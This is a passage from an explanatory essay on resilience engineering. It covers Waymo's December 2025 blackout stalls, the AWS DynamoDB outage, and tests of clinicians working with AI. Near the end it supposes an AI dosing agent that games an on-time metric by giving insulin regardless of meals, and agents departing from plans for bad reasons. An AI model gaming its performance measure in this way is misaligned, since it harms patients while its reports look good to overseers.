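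The risk that a lone pilot falls ill is easier to estimate. Australia's accident investigators counted about one incapacitated pilot for every 34,000 flights. With one pilot instead of two, the rate might be half that. An airline making 500,000 flights a year would then have about seven cases annually. If automation or ground staff failed to save one such flight in 100, the airline would lose an aircraft about every 14 years. If it previously had one fatal accident every ten years, its fatal accident rate would rise by about 70%. Many of these illnesses are mild, so the real increase could be much smaller, but the backup would still have to be very reliable.

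When one pilot is resting, the danger lasts only until that pilot wakes up and returns to the controls. The returning pilot may be groggy during an emergency and must quickly learn what has happened. In one simulator session, the pilot at the controls did not say which checklist items were complete, and the returning pilot wrongly assumed that some were. This is close to what Bainbridge described, because someone who has been out of touch with the flight has to take over at its most difficult moment.

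Smaller crews would also change how pilots gain experience. Sarter and colleagues point out that first officers learn partly by watching captains and discussing flights afterward. An airline with one pilot per aircraft would have to teach those lessons another way, and it would not know how well the new training worked until the last captains trained in two-pilot cockpits had retired.

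## Robotaxis in a blackout and an automated cloud failure

Robotaxis run with nobody at the wheel, and a small remote staff helps a large number of cars. Airlines are still only considering a change of this kind. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's cars needed that help at once. Two months earlier, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, spread through systems that normally run without human help. Engineers needed more than 14 hours to get most of them working again.

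Leveson thinks designers can usually foresee such problems, while Woods wants a reserve for the ones designers miss. Both companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong, so we can consider which problems foresight would have prevented and which only a reserve could have handled.

### A backlog at dark signals

The blackout began when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

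Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's statement *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later. But the cars' requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" and piled up. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, added what the city had recorded. The table combines the two.

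| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the burning substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
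| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company classed as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates how many the dark signals caused. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken stops for cars.

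City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA says the records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

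### A very good crash record

Waymo's cars rarely hurt anyone. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. The company's figures imply about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had. These are Waymo's calculations and they leave out freeways, but they use crash reports that the company must file with the federal government. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

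These statistics cover only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance. But the three delays to emergency crews that the city documented on 20 December are unlikely to outweigh 55 avoided serious crashes.

The worry is that hundreds of cars can stall at once, whereas crashes mostly happen one at a time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, asked in Fortune what would have happened if thousands of robotaxis had blocked the roads during an earthquake. Waymo's record so far fits Woods's expectation that large collapses make up a larger share of failures as systems grow.

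### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers the company has per car, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a robotaxi operator with a very large fleet has 50 remote workers who can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 100. On a normal evening the cars send 80 requests a minute, and none waits long.

A blackout raises the number of requests to 130 a minute. The staff can clear only 100 a minute, so the queue grows by 30 every minute and reaches 600 after 20 minutes. A new request then waits six minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as before and demand is only 30% above what they can handle.

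Recovery is slow. If demand falls to 90 a minute, the staff shorten the queue by only ten a minute and need an hour to clear it.

Waiting cars can also create more work by blocking each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for a Stanford law centre, Smith noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from that evening were blocking other robotaxis. If every 100 waiting cars cause five extra requests a minute, the queue after 20 minutes is about 1,000 instead of 600, and a new request waits ten minutes.

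Now suppose the power comes back and the other requests fall to 90 a minute. The waiting cars add another 50, so the staff receive 140 requests a minute and the queue keeps growing even though the blackout is over. The queue will shrink by itself only if it is below 200. Above that, someone has to clear it another way, such as by sending people to move the cars.

The company could respond to the original surge of 130 a minute in several ways.

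| Measure | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 15 more remote workers | They can clear 130 a minute, so no queue forms | Most evenings they have little to do, and 200 requests a minute would still swamp them |
| Tell every car that the area has lost power | If this prevents a quarter of the requests, about 98 a minute remain | It does not help in a flood |
| Take a quarter of the cars off the road | About 98 requests a minute remain | Cars need time to park, and passengers need another way home |
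| Alert managers when the wait reaches one minute | They find out after little more than three minutes | They still need something effective to do |

Waymo has since added an automatic alert for surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals. This is cheaper than hiring more staff and should work well in the next blackout.

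### Three explanations of the blackout

A Safety-I analyst would look for a common cause. In a blackout, one fire darkens the signals for every car in the area, so the cars' requests are not independent. If they were independent and averaged 80 a minute, a minute with 130 or more would happen by chance about once in ten years, and 20 such minutes in a row practically never. A planner who assumed independence would think 50 workers were plenty.

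The same fire can also weaken Waymo's remote support. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts suspected the blackout had interrupted mobile service between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo's filing does not mention this and attributes the delays to the volume of requests. But Waymo's own facilities lost power, and the company told the supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed its answers to first responders as well as to cars. The analyst would therefore recommend planning for these problems to happen at the same time, with backup power and communications and a separate team for the hotline.

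Resilience engineers would say that Waymo ran out of capacity for manoeuvre before its managers reduced the load. Koopman similarly called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By the company's timeline, it did so 55 minutes after the surge began.

Suspending the service earlier would have left some people without a ride when their trains had stopped. It might also have helped only if it had happened much earlier. The delayed ambulance set out only 14 minutes after the surge began, and reports to the city were most frequent after the suspension, when cars still had to get off the streets. Waymo has not published how busy its remote staff were between noon and five, so it is unclear whether a manager watching their workload could have seen the trouble coming.

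An analyst using Leveson's approach would examine the rule that made each car wait. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car at one junction but dangerous when hundreds of cars do it on roads that ambulances need. An STPA of the whole fleet might therefore produce a constraint such as "the number of cars waiting in traffic must not exceed what staff can clear in two minutes". Managers would need feedback on that number and a way to reduce it. Waymo added its surge alert only afterwards, which suggests that its managers lacked at least part of this feedback on the night. Smith suspected that companies may treat each car as independent when they need to manage the fleet as one system.

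Smith also wants to change what a car does while it waits for an answer. He thinks a car that pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't may not qualify as "level 4", the industry's label for cars that can reach a safe state without a person's help. If cars left the traffic before waiting, a slow answer would still delay the passenger but wouldn't hold up an ambulance, although in gridlock a car may have nowhere to go.

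The problem was foreseeable. City officials had reported dozens of stalled robotaxis before the state approved commercial service in August 2023. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Smith and a colleague, Matthew Wansley, had also called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff. Leveson's confidence in foresight looks justified here, but foresight did not help until someone with authority acted on it. The smaller outages may even have misled Waymo, because the confirmations had worked well in them.

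### The next surprises

The California DMV responded in April 2026 with new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must also report when their cars become immobilised, and the department can limit a company's fleet size if safety requires it.

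The 30-second rule directly addresses the time dispatchers spent on hold. A company can meet the two-minute rule by sending the order on time and still have cars that are stuck until a person helps them, so the rule would work much better if companies also had enough staff to help. San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and fleets are growing. In August the state approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger Waymo service area, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

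Waymo later had other problems that a blackout setting could not have solved. On the Fourth of July, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, the state barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and one had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A week later, cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

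Any of these would have been easy to put on a list of hazards. But Waymo now operates in 15 cities, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes its cars as continually meeting situations they have no set response for. This supports Woods, who would expect such a list to stay incomplete.

Waymo's response to the flood also shows a partial solution. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a registry of incidents, reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause. Some cars still blocked traffic, but with fewer cars on the road, fewer can get stuck. A company can reduce its fleet without knowing which streets will flood, and doing so would also help in a blackout or after an earthquake. However, the company has to be able to do it at short notice, because earthquakes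 give little or no warning.

### How a database disappeared from the address book

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the Amazon failure to two automated processes that interfered with each other, without any outside trigger. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and gets the addresses of machines that can respond.

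Those machines change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner writes plans specifying which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate locations so the others can continue if one fails.

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, the following happened:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
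2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of the latest.
3. The delayed Enactor finally applied its plan to DynamoDB's main address. Its check was out of date by then, so nothing stopped the old plan from replacing the new one.
4. The other Enactor had begun deleting very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come into use.

DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. The third step is like a nurse measuring a patient's blood sugar, getting called away, and giving the insulin an hour later without measuring again.

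Redundancy in a sense caused the failure, which required two Enactors to be running at once. AWS ran three Enactors to protect against losing one, and this made it possible for them to conflict. If each Enactor were out of action 1% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be out together only one-millionth of the time, but that calculation leaves out conflicts between Enactors that are working.

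### Fourteen hours of recovery

Engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 am, but the outage continued because other systems had fallen behind.

AWS rents out virtual servers, which run on a huge number of physical machines. A management system has to keep a lease on each machine, a kind of registration that expires unless renewed every few minutes. Renewal depended on the DynamoDB database, which was down, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When the database returned, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As in the robotaxi example, the backlog kept itself going after the original cause had gone.

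AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several fixes, and at 4:14 am they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management system's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every physical machine had a lease again.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends new virtual servers their network settings. The servers could start, but many could not connect to the network. An automatic health check tested some of them before their settings arrived and marked them as faulty, then marked them as healthy once the settings came through. These alternating results overloaded the checking system, and automatic safeguards took working equipment out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched off those safeguards, which brought the healthy equipment back. The health checks worked as intended, but in conditions their designers had not allowed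 for.

Engineers also had to make what Provan and colleagues would call a sacrifice judgement. In Lambda, a service that runs short programs on request, they held back less urgent jobs to protect those whose results customers needed immediately.

Some of the engineers' own tools had also stopped working, and they had to repair these before they could make further progress. For almost three hours, customers could not open a support case. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that holds account details was sending it invalid responses. The designers had made sure the site would keep working if that system did not respond, but they had not provided for invalid responses.

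### Where the fixes differ

The three explanations of the blackout also fit the cloud outage, and they lead to different repairs.

| Explanation | Robotaxis | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause or interaction that analysts missed | Plan for every car needing help while power and phones are down | Correct the order of checking, applying and deleting plans |
| Lost capacity for manoeuvre | Cut the fleet before staff are saturated, and practise doing it | Rehearse recovery, and keep repair tools independent of the services they repair |
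| A missing constraint or missing feedback | Limit how many cars can wait in traffic at once | Never delete a plan in use, and limit how much equipment a health check can remove |

AWS chose measures of all three kinds. It disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the timing error and add protection against wrong plans. It decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can lose when health checks fail. It is also building tests for the recovery process that collapsed, and a mechanism that accepts less new work as the queue grows.

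All sides of this debate should support that last mechanism. To a Safety-I engineer, it is a barrier against overload. Leveson could describe it as a constraint with feedback, and Woods as a way to keep some capacity free. Waymo's surge alert provides similar feedback, but a person still has to decide how to respond.

The main disagreement is over what to fund next. Leveson would probably spend more on analysing interactions before they cause trouble. Analysts using STPA would have asked what happens if the command "put this plan into effect" comes too late, and would have had a good chance of finding that an old plan could replace a newer one. To predict the whole outage, though, they would also have needed to foresee the deletion, the expired leases and the misleading health checks. If a cloud company's systems had 200 dangerous interactions and its analysts found 95% of them, ten would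 remain undetected.

Woods would put more money into people who can deal with those ten. The AWS recovery supports this, because the engineers had no procedure for the collapse they faced. But they could not have prevented the first failure, because DynamoDB became unreachable the moment the plan disappeared, too quickly for anyone to step in. A company has to rely on design to prevent failures this fast, and people can only shorten the disruption that follows. The robotaxi queue grew over minutes, so staff had a chance to intervene if someone was watching it and could take cars off the road.

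The engineers' improvisation also depended on earlier design work. They worked out for themselves what to slow down, restart and switch off, but their skill would have helped much less if nobody had built a way to limit incoming work or disable the automatic safeguards.

The most useful safeguards in both cases don't require anyone to predict the cause. A limit on waiting cars works whether a blackout, a flood or a software update has stopped them. A company could set that limit by running a drill. For example, several hundred parked cars could send test requests at once, with more cars added until the wait passes two minutes. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, including on the road where needed. If a drill showed that staff could handle requests from 400 cars but not 500, the regulator would have reason to cap the fleet at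 400 until the company hired more people or its cars needed less help.

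## Testing how clinicians and AI cope together

A robotaxi company can find out how much its remote staff can handle by sending them test requests until they fall behind. A hospital that gives its staff an AI system needs to know how they will cope when the AI is wrong or when something happens that nobody planned for, which is harder to find out. It could use the Resilience Assessment Grid, but the grid's ratings are opinions. Several newer methods instead deliberately put people and AI in difficult situations and record how they perform.

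### Risk and resilience in the same AI

For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) held 40 interviews with 35 people in English healthcare about what could make medical AI dangerous or safe. The interviews took place between August 2019 and August 2021, and the interviewees were 17 regulators, seven technology developers, six clinicians, three managers, a human factors expert and a patient representative. Many of them had in mind AI that reads medical images.

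Macrae sorted the answers into 25 pairs, each with a source of risk and a source of resilience that might counter it. The pairs fall into five groups, and the table shows one from each.

| Group | Source of risk | Source of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | AI takes apparently normal scans off the list, and a missed disease surfaces months later | Use AI for diseases that doctors have several chances to catch |
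| Organisational | Staff get little support in supervising AI | Train them, and let them override it |
| Technological | AI finds none of the problems it looks for, and staff assume the scan is normal | Make clear what the AI can't detect |
| Epistemic | Developers update AI faster than anyone can learn how it behaves | Match the pace of updates to the capacity to check them |
| Cultural | People assume that existing checks will catch the AI's errors | Assume that people and AI will both miss things |

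Macrae found that risk and resilience were "not easily separated", because interviewees moved freely between them. The same AI could often be a source of either. For example, a hospital could use it to replace a radiologist and save money, or to check the radiologist's work for errors.

The neat pairing is also partly a result of the method. Macrae began with a list of risks from an earlier study of a fatal Uber self-driving car crash, revised it, and derived a matching source of resilience for every risk. Some of these sources are little more than the absence of the risk, such as "governance systems", which is paired with "governance gaps". The interviews therefore can't show whether resilience is more than well-controlled risk.

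One developer thought the risks were minimal because "no one is going to deploy AI without supervision". Clinicians replied that only some areas of medicine had reliable ways to catch errors. To find out who is right, a hospital has to test the AI together with the people supervising it.

### Nurses with good and bad advice

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe joint activity testing, a way to test people and AI together that they have used at Ohio State University since 2020. Testers choose cases of varying difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it misleads. They measure the decisions people make with the AI's help and report the results for good and bad advice separately.

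Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the researchers' largest test, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and lab results, then rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others. Some cases came with no AI help, some with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, some with AI notes highlighting the relevant data, and some with both the prediction and the notes.

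When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% probably means that participants rated stable patients above emergency patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergency patients at 7 and stable patients at 3, a gap of four points. If bad advice moves the ratings to 4.6 and 5.4, stable patients are now 0.8 points higher. That is a swing of 4.8 points, or 120% of the original gap.

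The AI struggled with some cases that participants handled easily on their own. When participants saw its misleading predictions, they followed them, and mistook emergencies for stable patients and stable patients for emergencies. As with the nurse and the dosing software, the two checks were not independent. A hospital that had tested the participants and the AI separately might have expected each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

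Highlighting the relevant data did not significantly change the effect of a prediction, even when the data contradicted the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Woods likewise reported in his December 2025 slides that how much AI helped or harmed varied with the difficulty of the problem, and that explanations did not improve joint performance.

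Explanations may still help when the AI is reasonably accurate. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment on diagnosing respiratory failure. A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and 4.4 points with one. As the title indicates, explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model.

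### What an average hides

The invented results below show what a joint test of the insulin ward might produce. Each figure is the share of cases in which nurses make the right decision about the dose.

| Case | No software | Software is right | Software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the record clearly states that the patient is fasting | 95% | 99% | 60% |
| Hard: a colleague mentions in passing that lunch is late | 50% | 85% | 15% |

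If the software is right 95% of the time, nurses using it make the right decision in about 97% of easy cases and 82% of hard ones. Both averages are higher than without the software, so a manager who looked only at them would approve it. But when the software is wrong about a fasting patient, nurses using it make the wrong decision in 40% of cases, compared with 5% without it.

The same figures show that the software improves the average in hard cases as long as it is right more than half the time. In easy cases it has to be right about 90% of the time, because good advice helps nurses much less, while bad advice does just as much harm. The hospital might therefore turn off the software's advice when the answer is already obvious.

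*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published research, found that 76 of the 87 studies comparing people working alone with people using AI reported positive results. This is a good reason to use medical AI. It is also compatible with the nurse study, because a tool that is usually right can improve average performance and still mislead people badly when it is wrong.

The nurse study probably overstates how often nurses on a real ward would make mistakes. Most participants were students, although Morey and colleagues say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who can recover from its mistakes. Participants also judged old cases alone on a screen. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague, and in Woods's own theory such help is a large part of adaptive capacity. A fuller test would put a whole shift of nurses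 in a simulated ward, but would cost more per case.

### An AI that reads nurses' worries

Participants in the nurse study rated their concern on a screen, and no patient's care depended on these ratings, whereas a trial of an AI system called CONCERN measured patient deaths.

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on the patient more often and write more than hospital policy requires. They may have noticed a paler face or slight confusion before the vital signs change. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, an earlier paper on CONCERN, colleagues rarely look at these entries. On a paper chart, a nurse could at least put a coloured sheet at the front to alert them. CONCERN uses patterns in when and how often nurses record things to estimate the risk that the patient will get worse within a day, and shows the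 whole team a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the icon or to continue as usual. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

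| First serious event in the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Risk with CONCERN, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |

Patients in the CONCERN group also went home about 15 hours sooner on average. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

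The first row leaves out some deaths because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counts as a move. Since CONCERN led to more moves, it could have shifted some deaths out of the count, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 moves. It had roughly 133 fewer deaths and 58 more moves than that. Even if all 58 extra patients had died later, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

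This evidence is unusually good for a warning system, and far stronger than the evidence for Safety-II programmes without AI. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found mixed evidence that early warning scores reduce deaths, much of it from studies without random assignment.

CONCERN fits Hollnagel's view of variation because the model uses differences in how nurses work as information instead of counting them as departures from policy. Rossetti and colleagues do not present it as Safety-II, and Leveson could equally describe it as feedback that doctors had been missing. The trial supports making nurses' concern visible, whichever theory one prefers.

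It also did not measure how staff cope when the icon is wrong. A green icon beside a patient who is getting worse could mislead a doctor in the way the predictions misled the nursing students. The icon could also create a feedback loop. If nurses relax when they see green, they may check less and write less, which would give the model fewer signs of trouble and keep the icon green. If they relied on the model for years, they might also lose some of the skill it depends on, as Bainbridge warned about operators of automated plants. A hospital could watch for these problems by tracking how often nurses make extra checks on patients with green icons and running a joint activity test that includes misleading icons.

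### Scoring people when the advice goes bad

A hospital that ran such a test would need a way to score it. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes a stress test that compares people's performance before and after the AI's advice gets worse. Liu tried it on data from five earlier experiments with 1,074 people.

In one experiment, people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials.

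| Trials | Good moves | Compared with before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20, good advice | 69.6% | 100% |
| 21–25, bad advice | 20.8% | 30% |
| 26–30, bad advice | 32.8% | 47% |

The resilience score is the average of the last two figures in the right-hand column, about 0.39, where 1 would mean no loss. People adapted a little as they learned that the advice had become unreliable, but few returned to near their earlier level within ten trials.

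However, the score mixes the loss from following bad suggestions with the loss of good help. People had good help before the change, so they would have done worse without it even if they had ignored every bad suggestion. For example, a nurse who gets 80% of doses right with good software and 60% alone would score only 0.75 (60/80) even after adapting perfectly by ignoring the software as soon as it went wrong.

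Liu's other measure avoids this problem. It uses only cases in which the advice was wrong, and compares each person's answers before and after seeing the advice. In a study of judgements about art, accuracy on these cases fell from 51% to 34%. In a study of skin diagnoses by people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, it fell from 51% to 44%. Experience may explain the smaller drop, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

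In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A nurse who ignores all advice would look very resilient if tested only with wrong advice, so Liu recommends always reporting performance with good advice too. In another of the five experiments, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately but did not help them resist wrong advice. Hospitals should therefore be wary of training courses that measure only how accurately staff judge their own performance.

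### The highest stress a system can take

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) uses Woods's ideas to compare ten AI agent systems on 400 household tasks in a simulated home. Success rates alone don't show how much extra effort a system needs to recover from disruptions. Reflexion and CoPAL each succeeded about 56% of the time, but one needed 4.8 times as much extra effort as the other.

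Another of its measures, stress capacity, is the highest level of disturbance at which performance is still acceptable. To find it, testers raise the disturbance step by step and check progress, completion, recovery effort, stability and safety against minimum standards.

A hospital could score a simulated lunch hour in the same way. In this invented example, two wards face more and more problems at once, and at least 95% of insulin doses must get a proper check.

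| Problems at once | Doses checked on ward A | Doses checked on ward B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 20% |

Both wards have a stress capacity of two problems, and ward B does slightly better up to that point. Beyond it, ward B's performance collapses, while ward A keeps most of its checks going. Woods's graceful extensibility describes what happens beyond the limit, so a hospital needs the whole table, not just the highest acceptable level.

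The metric's definition of "acceptable" could also hide a danger. It divides each result by its minimum standard, then averages the lowest few scores. If it uses the lowest two, a system that scores 0.8 on safety and 1.3 on progress averages 1.05 and passes. That may be tolerable for a simulated robot tidying a kitchen, but a hospital should require a separate pass on safety.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* leaves out Woods's fourth kind of resilience, sustained adaptability, because it is harder to observe while an agent carries out a task. It is also harder to observe on a hospital ward. An hour-long drill can show whether nurses cope with a software fault, but not whether the hospital will still adapt well after five years of new software and new caterers.

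### Can a planned test contain a surprise?

A drill can surprise nurses only with problems its writers have already thought of. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes unexpected conditions as rare and often the result of subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate. If testers had thought of false readings exactly 1.2 seconds apart, for instance, they would have had the software on Qantas flight 72 corrected before it flew. Morey and colleagues accept that no test before deployment can cover the full variety of real situations, and Liu says that a resilience score is meaningful only in relation to the challenge that produced it.

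Such tests could still reveal something about readiness for surprises if the same abilities help with many different problems. Noticing that a recommendation doesn't fit the patient, postponing a dose and getting help quickly are useful whether the problem comes from a late lunch or a fault nobody has seen before.

Researchers could check whether these abilities carry over to disturbances that staff have not practised. Outsiders would write 12 simulated disturbances for 20 wards, and every ward would practise six and then face the other six without warning. If the wards that did best on the practised drills also did best on the new ones, the score would reflect some general ability to cope; otherwise it would mainly reflect rehearsal. The researchers could then follow the wards for a few years to see whether those with high scores had fewer injuries, a link not yet shown for any of these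 measures.

A ward that passed 20 unfamiliar drills in a row could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 14%, and that figure applies only to disturbances similar to the ones in the drills. Hospitals can therefore measure adaptive capacity before harm occurs, but only by sampling it. They can learn from one bad drill that a ward is brittle, but can't prove that it is ready for anything, even with many good drills.

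Tests will always miss something, so Morey and colleagues want them to help staff recognise and recover from AI failures as well as list faults to patch. One of their design principles is that a machine should show people how its assumptions may differ from the actual situation, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. The dosing software could do this by displaying "assumes lunch at 12:30" beside every recommendation. A nurse who knew that lunch was late would then see the problem.

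*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews research on newer AI that can carry out several steps on its own. Only two of the 13 reports that met its criteria had evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. The review recommends that future studies examine how nurses and AI respond to failure together.

Hospitals will also have to keep checking an AI system after they start using it. A clinician told Macrae that hospitals should keep auditing 10% of the images it reads. Suppose an AI reads 200 scans a day and misses a disease in one scan in every 1,000. The audit would cover 20 scans a day and find a miss about every 50 days, by which time the AI would have missed about ten patients. Auditing every scan for the first month after each update would find about six misses, early enough for doctors to call most of those patients back.

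## How much freedom AI agents should have to improvise

The dosing software on the insulin ward can only recommend a dose. Suppose the hospital replaces it with an AI agent that can also message the kitchen, postpone doses and start the pump. One day lunch is late, and the agent asks the kitchen about the delay, postpones the insulin and tells the nurse. If a nurse did this, Hollnagel would call it useful variation. But an agent that can depart from the timetable could also do so for a bad reason, so the hospital has to decide how much freedom to give it.

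### What nurses bring to an adjustment

Safety-II treats variation in people's work as a resource because people mostly adjust sensibly. In a hospital, this assumes that staff share the hospital's goals, know what is happening around them and care how things turn out. These assumptions usually hold for nurses, but each is less certain for an AI agent.

An AI system may optimize for what its developers measured instead of what they wanted. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they used past spending to measure how sick people were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Similarly, if a hospital judged its dosing agent by the share of doses given on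 time, the agent would score best by giving insulin at 12:15 whether or not lunch had arrived. Nurses also try to meet targets, but they are with the patient and can see whether lunch has arrived.

An agent's knowledge of context depends on its data. It can follow every ward's lunch orders at once, which no nurse can, but it will miss what nobody writes down. Reed, who coordinates responses to outages for a living, told software engineers in his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2* about an outage that happened because someone came back from holiday. He doubts that an AI summarising the written record would ever find such a cause.

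Agents also have no career or reputation to lose. Reed says that people who turn out to be wrong usually feel a little bad and want to talk it over, whereas an AI cheerfully agrees that it was wrong and is just as confident in its next answer. But having something to lose can also lead people to hide problems. Leveson described staff who hid minor incidents when low counts earned rewards.

Nurses also differ from one another, which limits the damage from any one bad habit. If a hospital group runs the same agent on 500 wards and the agent handles a missing lunch order badly, it may repeat the mistake on every ward.

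### Agents that leave the checking to others

Clearly assigning responsibility may partly make up for the lack of a personal stake. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had a single agent and a team of nine each write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

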